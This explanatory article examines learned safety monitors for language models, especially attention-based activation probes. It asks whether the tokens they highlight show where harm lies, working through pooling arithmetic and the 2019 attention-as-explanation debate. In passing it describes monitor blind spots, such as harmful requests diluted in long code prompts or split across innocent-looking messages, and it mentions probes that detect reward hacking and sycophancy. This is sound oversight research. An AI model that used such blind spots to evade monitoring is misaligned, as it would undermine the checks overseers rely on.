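# Do the tokens a learned monitor flags show where the problem is?

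## What does a learned monitor do when it flags a token?

A learned monitor is a classifier that scores the inputs or outputs of a language model for signs of misuse or misbehavior. AI companies run these monitors alongside their chatbots and agents. When a score passes a threshold, the company can block the reply, run a slower check or send the conversation to a person. Many monitors can also shade some words in the text more darkly than others, and readers can easily assume the problem is in the darker words.

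Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with an office network, and the chat runs to 6,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The monitor gives the whole chat a single score, well above the threshold, and the reviewer who opens the case sees three shaded words: "credentials", "quietly" and "tonight". What the shading means depends on how the monitor turned 6,000 tokens into one score and what its makers trained it to do.

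### Probes and activations

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation has 8,192 numbers. A probe is a small monitor that takes these activations as input, often from a single layer, instead of processing the text again.

Probes are attractive because they need little extra compute. The model already computes its activations to answer, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put this at about 16,000 operations per token for one common design, compared with 140 billion for prompting Llama-3.3-70B to do the same task. Their probes were designed to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm, and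 did about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors.

Google uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed comparably to a prompted Gemini model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also tested a cascade that used the probe's result in clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though with wide error bars. Probes can also monitor the model's own behavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect, in real time, when an agent is collecting reward by cheating on its task.

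A token's activation carries information about the text before it as well as about the token itself. Many probes rely on this and use only the last token's activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose the last token for most of their probes because the relevant information would then be in the preceding context. A flagged token may therefore mark where the model's activations reflect something that appeared several sentences earlier.

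### From many tokens to one score

The probe learns a list of numbers, $\theta$. For each token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, it multiplies $\theta$ entry by entry with the token's activation $x_j$, a list of the same length, and adds up the products. The result, $\theta \cdot x_j$, is the token's value. A positive value counts as evidence of harm and a negative one as evidence against it. Pooling is the rule that turns the $n$ values into one score for the text.

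Mean pooling averages the values:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \theta \cdot x_j$$

A flagged token here is one with a high value. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rule lends itself to heat maps of per-token values. Such a map accounts for the whole score, but three words shaded dark on it may account for very little. In the office-network chat, every token has a weight of 1/6,000, so three words with a value of 20 each would together raise the score by 0.01. If the score is well above 0.01, most of it must come from the thousands of unshaded tokens.

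Maximum pooling keeps only the highest value:

$$\text{score} = \max_{j}\; \theta \cdot x_j$$

Under this rule, a single token sets the score, and the other tokens' values don't affect it unless one of them exceeds that token's value. If the reviewer's monitor worked this way, two of the three shaded words had no effect on the score.

Softmax pooling lies between the mean and the maximum. It gives each token a weight that grows with its value, and the weights sum to one:

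$$\text{score} = \sum_{j} a_j\,(\theta \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot x_j/\phi)}{\sum_k \exp(\theta \cdot x_k/\phi)}$$

The temperature $\phi$ controls how strongly the weights favor the tokens with the highest values. For example, if four tokens have values 0, 0, 4 and −1, their mean is 0.75 and their maximum is 4. With a temperature of 5, which McKenzie and colleagues used, the third token gets 44% of the weight and the score is 1.60. With a temperature of 1, it gets 96% and the score is 3.83. Since a token's weight depends on its value, a flagged token is one with a high value compared with the rest of the text.

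Attention pooling separates the two. The probe learns one list of numbers, the query $q$, to set the weights, and another, $v$, to set the values:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j} a_j\,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot x_k)}$$

A probe of this form is called an attention probe. A map of its weights highlights the tokens with the highest $a_j$, which count most in the average, but a heavily weighted token can have a value near or below zero. Each new token also adds a positive amount to the denominator, so the weights of all earlier tokens shrink as the chat goes on, even though their activations don't change.

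The attention probe is a recent design, developed to classify accurately rather than to show where a problem is. Kantamneni and colleagues were testing sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a larger set of more readable features, and needed a strong baseline that used every token. Autoencoder probes with maximum pooling beat last-token probes on 19.6% of their datasets, but adding attention probes to the comparison reduced that share to 8.7%. McKenzie and colleagues then compared six pooling rules and chose attention, which performed slightly better than softmax and the mean.

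In August 2025 the research group EleutherAI published a version with a learned term for a token's position and several heads, each a query that produces its own set of weights. Eight heads mostly beat mean pooling, while a single head gave mixed results. More heads also spread the weights more evenly over the text. The group said only that the patterns in the maps were "sometimes illuminating", and gave the example of a set of short biographies in which the probe put its weight on gender-related words. Kramár and colleagues later placed a small neural network between the activations and the pooling step.

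The rule for combining token scores can determine whether a monitor catches most harmful requests or almost none. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in very long prompts that were mostly program code. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the requests and an attention probe missed 88%, both after training on short texts. A probe that summed the maximum from each of several heads missed only 0.4%, but it also flagged nearly 8% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over a long text dilutes the high scores of a short passage. Taking the maximum avoids this, but a high score on one harmless token among hundreds of thousands can then cause a false alarm.

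On shorter texts, no pooling rule is best on every dataset. Researchers usually compare monitors by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit covering 20 subject areas, probes on the last token averaged 0.952, maximum pooling 0.885 and the mean over all tokens 0.853. McKenzie and colleagues, however, found that last-token probes consistently did poorly on their data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention pooling did much worse than mean pooling on both of its datasets. These figures measure how well a probe ranks whole texts, so developers who choose a probe by them may get one that can't show where the problem is, such as a last-token probe, which scores only the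 last token.

### Labels for whole texts

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 texts, each with a single label for the whole text, either attack or harmless. Training adjusts a probe until its scores agree with those labels. Two probes that give every text the same score therefore fit the labels equally well, even if they flag different words.

Machine-learning researchers call this situation multiple instance learning, or MIL. The labeled collection is a bag and the items in it are instances. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, state the usual assumption: every instance has a label $y_k$ of 0 or 1, which the training process never sees, and the label of the bag is

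$$Y = \max_k\, y_k$$

so that one positive instance makes the whole bag positive. Their leading application was histopathology, the study of tissue under the microscope. A digital slide is too large to process in one piece, so software cuts it into patches. The patches are the instances, and the diagnosis for the slide is the label of the bag.

Their pooling rule closely resembles the attention probe. It turns each instance into a list of numbers $h_k$ and takes a weighted average:

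$$z = \sum_k a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\!\big(w \cdot \tanh(V h_k)\big)}{\sum_i \exp\!\big(w \cdot \tanh(V h_i)\big)}$$

Here $w$ and $V$ are learned, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A classifier then scores $z$. If that classifier is linear, with learned numbers $v$, its score is $v \cdot z = \sum_k a_k (v \cdot h_k)$. This is the attention probe's formula, with patches in place of tokens. The remaining difference is that the weights $a_k$ come from a small two-layer network here, while the simplest attention probes get them from a single multiplication by the query.

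Ilse and colleagues hoped that the high weights in a positive bag would fall on the positive instances, so that a doctor could see the suspect regions along with the diagnosis. They had reason to be cautious, because earlier MIL methods that scored single instances had done so inaccurately and had disagreed with one another. In pathology, researchers can test this hope by comparing the weights with a specialist's outline of the tumor on a slide. Chat monitors use the same architecture and the same kind of label, so the pathology results are relevant to them.

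*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) applies the MIL framing to a safety monitor for models that handle both images and text. The monitor treats the output as a bag and each token's activation as an instance, because a harmful output contains many neutral tokens. Training also penalizes weights that spread widely over the text. A sharp map from this monitor is therefore partly a product of the penalty, which favors concentrated weights regardless of which tokens they fall on.

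The analogy with slides has limits. Ilse and colleagues assume that instances have no order and do not depend on one another, whereas the activations in a chat build on what came before. The assumption that one bad instance makes a bad bag is also doubtful for conversations. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that averaging rules did best on their data because the stakes of a conversation often depend on every token in it. A request that the user has split into innocent-looking steps may contain no single token that anyone could label as harmful. When telling tokens exist but are rare, labels for whole texts may do little to train the probe to find them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* offers this explanation for the weak results of attention pooling.

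### Faithful, well placed or merely convincing

A reviewer who asks whether the three shaded words are "right" could be asking about faithfulness, localization or plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what moved the monitor's score. Localization is how well the flagged tokens match the location of the problem. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping faithfulness separate from plausibility and treating it as a matter of degree. They also argued against using human-supplied correct answers to measure faithfulness, because a good explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Localization therefore needs a separate measurement.

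A common check on faithfulness is the deletion test, which removes the items an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the score changes. Suppose that in the training data attackers often wanted things done "tonight" and ordinary users rarely did. The reviewer deletes "tonight" from the office-network chat and the score drops below the threshold. The flag was faithful, but the harm is forty lines away, where the user asks for a script that copies the payroll database to a private server. McKenzie and colleagues found a milder case, in which the word "emergency" in a question about using an emergency exit was enough to trigger their probe.

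Now suppose the map shades the request for the script, where a security specialist would point. The reviewer deletes the request and the score hardly changes, because the score came from the long command-line output the user had pasted in. The flag is in the right place but unfaithful, since the text it marks contributed little to the score. A reviewer who trusts it will judge this chat correctly but misunderstand the monitor, which will also flag the next administrator who pastes in similar but harmless output.

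Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case of all. Their example was a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge wrongly takes for the program's reasoning. Looking at an explanation is little help in judging whether it is faithful, because anyone who could tell that way would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Even if people work better with the explanations than without them, that doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the maps showed nothing about how the model reached its answers.

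## Is a token's weight the same as its effect on the score?

A token's weight is different from its effect on the score. A heavily weighted token can contribute almost nothing if its value is near zero, and removing it can make the text look more harmful.

### The arithmetic of one head

Suppose the probe pools only the three shaded words from the office-network chat. "Quietly" has a weight of 0.70 and a value of 0.2, "credentials" has 0.25 and 4.0, and "tonight" has 0.05 and −1.0. Writing $v_j$ for the value $v \cdot x_j$, the score is

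$$s = \sum_j a_j v_j = 0.14 + 1.00 - 0.05 = 1.09$$

Token $j$ contributes $a_j v_j$ to the score. A map of the weights would show "quietly" as by far the darkest word, but "credentials" contributes 1.00 of the 1.09.

Contributions divide up the score that the probe gave. A reviewer may instead want to know what the score would have been without a certain word. If the probe leaves token $j$ out of the pool, the other weights add up to only $1 - a_j$. The softmax scales them up until they sum to one again, so each remaining weight $a_k$ becomes $a_k/(1 - a_j)$. The new score is

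$$s_{-j} = \frac{s - a_j v_j}{1 - a_j}$$

and the drop in the score is

$$s - s_{-j} = \frac{s(1 - a_j) - s + a_j v_j}{1 - a_j} = \frac{a_j (v_j - s)}{1 - a_j}$$

The sign of this effect depends on $v_j - s$. Since $s$ is the weighted average of all the values, a token raises the score only if its value is above that average.

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution | Score without it | Effect on the score |
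|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quietly | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 3.17 | −2.08 |
| credentials | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | +0.97 |
| tonight | 0.05 | −1.0 | −0.05 | 1.20 | −0.11 |

Removing "quietly", the top-weighted word, nearly triples the score. Its value and contribution are both positive, but it takes up 70% of the weight in an average that "credentials" would otherwise dominate. If the threshold were 1, removing "credentials" would stop the monitor from flagging the chat.

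Contributions also have a weakness because they depend on where zero lies. Many probes add a constant to the pooled score. Adding 2 to every value and subtracting 2 from that constant leaves every text's score unchanged, because the weights sum to one. But the contribution of "quietly" rises to 1.54, just above the 1.50 of "credentials", while the effects in the last column stay the same.

Those effects can mislead too. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, dropping either one leaves the score at 4, even though the whole score comes from those two tokens. The formula also covers only removing a token from the pool. Deleting a word from the chat makes the language model compute new activations for every later token, which changes their weights and values.

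The difference $v_j - s$ also appears in work on other methods of explanation. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a text classifier with a single attention layer. They derived its gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as a token's input changes slightly. In the probe's notation, the result is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j} = a_j\big[\,v + (v_j - s)\,q\,\big]$$

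The first term comes from the change in the token's value and the second from the change in its weight. Both scale with $a_j$, which helps explain why weights and gradients often correlate. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper networks. They also analyzed LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. For long texts, LIME's rating of a word was roughly proportional to the word's contribution minus the placeholder's. They concluded that gradients and LIME both reveal more than the weights do.

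### What the weights leave out

Softmax weights are never negative, so a map of them shades evidence for harm and evidence against it in the same way. Lopardo and colleagues give an example from a classifier of positive and negative reviews. All the methods they compared marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that it counted against a positive rating. Only the maps based on attention weights ranked "popular" highest.

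Pathologists face the same problem with benign mimics, healthy tissue that resembles cancer. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier may give such a patch a high weight because it is strong evidence that the slide is healthy. A doctor who reads the map as showing suspected cancer would mistake the patch for a tumor. In a chat, the equivalent might be a sentence in which the user mentions a signed contract for security testing.

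The weights also sum to one on every text, including harmless ones. Suppose a second chat has the same three weights, 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, but values of −3, −2 and −4. Its score is −2.8, which is strong evidence that it is harmless, yet its map is identical to the first chat's. Software that scales the colors to each text will always shade the token with the highest weight darkly, even when the text is harmless.

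*What Softmax Throws Away* (Yu and Ha, 2026) describes a related loss of information. If every item in the pool appeared ten times, the sum of the weighted values and the total that divides it would both grow tenfold, so the average would stay the same. Each copy would have a tenth of the original weight, which would only make the map paler. Yu and Ha replace the divisor with one that grows more slowly than the sum. At the setting they used for most of their tests, ten copies would raise the output by about 23%. They mainly tested the new rule on models that predict links in changing networks, where it improved predictions in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They did not test it on safety monitors.

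Weights matter least when the values are nearly equal. The score always lies between the lowest and the highest value, so if every value is between 1.0 and 1.2, no choice of weights can move the score by more than 0.2. Nearly equal values may be common in chats, because the activations of later tokens carry information about what came before. They are also one reason researchers debating whether attention explains a model's output could swap its attention weights for very different ones and barely change the output.

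Training has little influence on the weights in such texts. It adjusts the query according to how much the score would change:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial q} = \sum_j a_j (v_j - s)\, x_j$$

When all the values are equal, every term is zero. EleutherAI starts its queries at zero, so at first no token gets extra weight for its content, and training on a text with nearly equal values does little to change that. For the same reason, a probe that started from a random query could keep an arbitrary pattern on these texts. Its map would look as definite as any other, but the pattern would barely affect the score.

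### Several heads and extra layers

With several heads, each head has its own weights and values, and the probe adds up the results. A developer who wants a single map of weights has to combine them, usually by taking each token's average or maximum across the heads. Either method can give a higher rank to a token that contributes less to the score. Suppose one head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens with values of 0.1 and 0, and another gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8 with values of 0 and 3. The first token ranks higher by average weight (0.55 against 0.45) and by maximum weight (0.9 against 0.8), but it contributes 0.09 to the score while the second contributes 2.40. Contributions can be added across heads, which gives a single map of each token's effect on the score.

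EleutherAI measured how much extra heads flatten the weights, using entropy, which is highest when every token has the same weight. For each text and head, the group divided the entropy of the weights by the entropy of even weights over an equally long text. This ratio is 1 for even weights and 0.68 for the three-word example. The group averaged the results for probes with one, two and eight heads on two collections of datasets. Going from one head to two raised the ratio in most cases, and going from two to eight raised it again, though the level varied greatly between datasets. Accuracy also mostly improved at each step, so the probes that classified better tended to have more even weights.

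These results describe only the weights. If three tokens have equal weights and values of 0.2, 4.0 and −1.0, the entropy of the weights is as high as possible, but the score comes mainly from the second token. Averaging the entropy over heads also hides whether the heads give high weights to the same tokens. EleutherAI's probes include a learned term for position, so a token can get a high weight partly because it is near the end of the text.

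Layers added after pooling matter more than layers added before it. Kramár and colleagues placed a small neural network before pooling in their attention probe. It processes each token separately, so the probe's score is still a sum of token contributions. A nonlinear network after pooling receives only the combined result, so there is no single correct way to divide its output among the tokens.

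The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments has ten heads by default. It slides a window of ten tokens along the text, computes a weighted average within each window and keeps the highest average. It rescales the weights inside every window, so a token with a tiny share of the weight over the whole text can have most of the weight in the highest-scoring window and largely determine the score. Heavily weighted tokens outside that window have no effect on the score. For this probe, a map of the weights over the whole text could point the reviewer to the wrong passage even if every value had the same sign.

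### What published maps display

Recent papers differ in which of these quantities they show. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* maps the weights of an attention probe for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. The map shows weights standardized by their spread across the reply and gives only the highest weight in raw form. In the paper's example, 0.38 of the weight falls on the answer word that repeats the user's mistake. This makes sense because the sycophantic and candid replies in the training data differ mainly in that word. A probe that had learned this would probably also give a high weight to the answer word in a candid reply, which is in the same position. The value would distinguish the two replies, but the map omits it.

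The map also shows weights averaged over three probes trained from different random starts. The researchers average the probes' scores too, but multiplying the average weights by the average values would not, in general, give the average score. The paper's heat map for a mean-pooling probe, with red for deceptive and blue for honest, does track each token's contribution to the score. Both maps use the same scaling for display, so a reader could easily think they measure the same kind of thing.

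Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, use weight times value instead. They built monitors to detect when a small Llama model had changed its answer because of a hint in the question. Their probe pools the tokens separately at six layers and then combines the six results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_l c_l \sum_j a_{l,j}\, v_{l,j} + b$$

Here $c_l$ is a learned number for layer $l$ and $b$ is a constant. Token $j$ contributes $c_l\, a_{l,j}\, v_{l,j}$ to the score at layer $l$. The formula allows $c_l$ to be negative, so leaving it out could reverse the contribution's sign. Ferreira and colleagues found that the contributions tended to concentrate on the token that gave the model's answer, with no other consistent pattern. Their plots average over many examples, training runs and versions of the model, so the plots show how the probe usually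 works. A reviewer would need to do the same calculation for a single chat to learn what raised its score.

### Making contributions exact

Additive MIL, the method of Javed and colleagues, extends exact contributions to models with a nonlinear classifier. A standard attention model for pathology adds up the weighted features of all patches and then applies a small neural network $g$ to the total. Additive MIL applies $g$ to each patch first and adds up the outputs:

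$$\text{standard: } g\Big(\sum_i a_i h_i\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{additive: } \sum_i g(a_i h_i)$$

Each $g(a_i h_i)$ is the contribution of one patch, which can be positive or negative. If the task has several classes, such as subtypes of kidney cancer, $g$ produces a separate contribution for each class, whereas a weight can't show which class a patch supports. If $g$ is linear, the two formulas are the same, so an ordinary attention probe is already additive.

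The drawback of the additive model is that $g$ never processes two patches together. Suppose $g$ outputs zero until its input exceeds 1 and then outputs the excess, and two patches have weighted features of 0.6 each. The standard model applies $g$ to their sum, 1.2, and gets 0.2, while the additive model applies $g$ to each 0.6 separately and gets zero. A monitor might need to combine messages in this way to catch a chat in which the user asks for a copy of a database in one message and for a way to switch off the access logs in another. Javed and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint makes the model less expressive, but found no practical example of this in their tests, where accuracy was mostly similar or better. Those tests were on tissue slides, where a single patch of tumor can settle the diagnosis, so the results may not carry over to requests that are harmful only in combination.

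Some interaction remains in Additive MIL, because the softmax still sets each patch's weight relative to all the others. This limits the paper's claim that the contributions are proportional to Shapley values. A Shapley value, from game theory, averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could be added. The claim holds if the other patches keep their weights when one is missing, but not if the softmax recomputes them. With recomputed weights, and counting an empty pool as zero, the Shapley values in the three-word example are −0.91, 2.52 and −0.52, compared with contributions of 0.14, 1.00 and −0.05, so "quietly" again changes sign.

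Under other pooling rules, a patch's contribution can be closer to the effect of removing it. *Interpretable and Interactive Deep Multiple Instance Learning for Dental Caries Classification* (2021) presents one such rule for finding tooth decay in X-rays, in which the weights need not sum to one. If the weights of the remaining patches total less than a fixed number $K_{\min}$, removing a patch with weight $w_i$ and local prediction $\tilde{y}_i$ lowers the overall prediction by exactly $w_i \tilde{y}_i / K_{\min}$, because the other patches do not take over its share. Above that limit, the paper gives the effect as zero. With $K_{\min} = 1$ and two decayed patches in the image, removing either one should leave the prediction unchanged, since the other is enough for the diagnosis.

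## What did the debate over attention as explanation settle?

The debate settled that attention weights alone can't establish which words produced a classifier's output. It left open how often the weights identify the right words anyway, and later work suggests that this varies with the task and the model. Most of the debate took place in 2019 and concerned small text classifiers rather than monitors for chatbots, but those classifiers pooled their tokens in nearly the same way as an attention probe.

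### The classifiers of 2019

In a typical model, an encoder first turned each word into a list of numbers, $h_j$. The usual encoder was a BiLSTM, a network that processes the text once in each direction, so a word's list can carry information from anywhere in the text. An attention layer then gave each word a weight $a_j$, by almost the same two-layer formula that Ilse and colleagues used for patches of tissue. The model averaged the lists with those weights and applied a linear layer to the result:

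$$\text{output} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_j a_j h_j\Big)$$

$\sigma$ maps the score to the range from 0 to 1. The attention layer uses the same learned numbers on every text, just as a probe uses the same query. The score inside $\sigma$ is again a weighted sum, in which word $j$ has the value $\theta \cdot h_j$. The main difference is that researchers trained the encoder and the attention layer together, whereas a probe's developers leave the language model unchanged.

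### Very different weights, same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested such models on ten datasets. Seven were binary classification tasks, such as judging whether a movie review was positive or whether a hospital discharge summary carried the code for diabetes. The other three involved answering questions or comparing two sentences.

If attention weights explain the output, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients and with leave-one-out, which is the change in the output when a word is removed from the text. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For the BiLSTM models, the average $\tau$ between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the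 dataset and class, and the average between attention weights and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed better with each other than with attention.

A simpler encoder that processed each word on its own did much better, with an average $\tau$ of 0.48 to 0.84 for gradients. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the trouble, because it mixes information from many words into each list while the map shows the weight on a single word. But part of the gap between the encoders comes from their method. They held the weights fixed when computing gradients, so the score changes at a rate of $a_j\theta$ as $h_j$ changes. Since $\theta$ is the same for every word, ranking the lists by gradient is the same as ranking them by weight. In an attention probe, the $\tau$ between the weights and such gradients would be exactly 1, whatever the probe had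 learned. Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, and the simple encoder scored higher on it too, by about 0.375 on average.

The weak correlations show that the rankings disagree, but not which is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither gradients nor leave-one-out should be treated as ground truth. Leave-one-out, for example, can miss evidence that appears twice.

They next shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times, without changing the text, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when a single word had held most of the weight. In one negative movie review, the word "waste" had the heaviest weight, and the model put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. The median change in that probability after shuffling was 0.006.

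Jain and Wallace then searched each text for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. The divergence often came close to that maximum. In the movie review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. The clearest exception was the set of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace guessed that a few words in those notes are enough to identify the diagnosis.

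Both tests are easy to run on the three words from the office-network chat. "Quietly", "credentials" and "tonight" had weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and values of 0.2, 4.0 and −1.0, which gave a score of 1.09. Shuffling the weights changes the score a great deal, with the six possible assignments giving scores from −0.45 to 2.80. The change would be much smaller if the values were nearly equal. An alternative map is still easy to find, because weights of 0.05, 0.406 and 0.544, in the same order, also give 1.09. On that map the darkest word is "tonight", which counts against harm.

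An alternative attention map is easier to find when there are more tokens. The new weights only have to sum to one and give the same score, and 6,000 weights can do that in many ways. A long chat therefore almost certainly has another map. The shuffling test is more informative because its result depends on how much the values differ.

### How many words must go before the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items from the pool and rescaled the remaining weights. The formula for a token's effect on the score comes from the same calculation. They used classifiers with five or ten classes, trained on product, restaurant and movie reviews and on questions from Yahoo Answers. Some models pooled words directly, while others pooled words into sentences and then sentences into a document. They altered only the final pooling step.

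Removing the item with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But even when the two weights differed by as much as 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the models that pooled sentences and used bidirectional GRU encoders, which are similar to BiLSTMs, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, even though most texts had only a handful of sentences. Serrano and Smith thought this was partly because several sentences can each reveal the topic.

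They then removed items in order of weight until the predicted class changed. If the weights ranked importance well, no other ranking should regularly change the class with fewer removals. One alternative ranked items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and another by that gradient times the weight. In a linear attention probe, the first would rank tokens by value and the second by contribution.

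Ranking by attention weight took fewer removals to change the model's decision than a random order, but often more than ranking by gradient or by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often reduced the number slightly further. These results favor showing contributions instead of weights, and the comparison doesn't rely on invented weights that the model would never produce.

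For many of the models, none of the rankings gave a short explanation. When a model pooled hundreds of words, its decision often stayed the same until a large share of them had been removed, and in several comparisons the median share was all or nearly all of the words. A reviewer could delete every dark word on such a model's attention map and still get the same decision.

Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its two nearest neighbors on either side, and sooner still with no encoder at all. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that the bidirectional GRUs spread the evidence from a few telling words over the lists of many other words. As a result, weights on those lists don't correspond closely to weights on the original words.

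### What counts as an alternative explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with a layer that is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that layer and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce those weights.

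A researcher can type the weights 0.05, 0.406 and 0.544 into a probe by hand, but for the probe to compute them, its query would have to change. A suitable query probably exists for one chat, because with 8,192 adjustable numbers and 6,000 tokens, some query can produce any set of positive weights, provided that no token's activation is an exact combination of the others. But the probe uses the same query on every chat, and the new query would probably ruin its scores on the others. A real alternative would be a complete probe that matches the original's scores on all the chats but weights the tokens differently.

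Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. A researcher who wants a plausible account of a decision can accept several, but a reviewer who asks which words moved this monitor's score needs an answer about this monitor. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the existence of alternatives should worry anyone who wants a single faithful account.

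Jacovi and Goldberg traced the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace's test depends on the assumption that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so one decision shouldn't have two very different explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Two classifiers might reach the same answers by different routes, and then two different attention maps could each be faithful to its own classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected that people would find counterexamples to any explanation method, since every explanation simplifies the model and must be wrong somewhere.

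### When did attention matter?

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using six of the binary classification datasets. In the first, they checked whether the models needed attention by retraining each one with equal weights for all words and comparing F1, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb movie reviews. It fell by less than 0.01 on two sets of news texts and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short movie-review sentences. They dropped the news datasets from the later tests, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and kept SST as a borderline case.

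Next they trained eight copies of the model from different random starts to see how much the attention weights vary from the random start alone. On SST, the copies weighted the words similarly. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed a great deal between copies, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising. This variation is also a reason to be cautious about the maps, because a pattern that changes with the random start is partly an accident of training.

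For the third test, they took the weights from the trained BiLSTM, froze them and used them in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this model too. The last test trained an adversary, a complete second model that had to match the first one's outputs across the dataset while keeping its attention weights as far away as possible:

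$$\text{loss} = \text{difference in outputs} - \lambda \times \text{difference in weights}$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the weights to differ. The table shows the F1 of the word-by-word model with weights from each source, including the adversary.

| Weights used in the word-by-word model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
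| Learned by the model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped on all four datasets, so they were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were mostly poor guides, and on SST and IMDb they were worse than equal weights. But this test measures how useful the weights are to a different model, not how well they explain the BiLSTM's own output. The BiLSTM had also processed the whole text, so its weights may carry some of what it had computed about the answer.

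The results partly supported Jain and Wallace on whether an adversary could exist. On each of the four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary with about the same F1 as the original model. Its attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.41 to 0.51, out of a possible 0.69. On IMDb, its outputs differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. Pushing the weights further apart usually worsened the match between outputs more than the search on single texts had suggested. The exception was SST, where the weights could change with almost no effect on the match.

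Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that the type of task explains much of the conflict. They compared classifiers of single texts with models that process two texts, such as a question and a passage. On single texts, training with equal attention weights lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it lowered accuracy by 41.8 points to 33.9%, close to chance for three classes. Accuracy fell this far because, in the models they describe, the second text affects the output only through the weights, so equal weights remove its influence. The result shows that attention is essential in such a model, but not that it picks out the right words.

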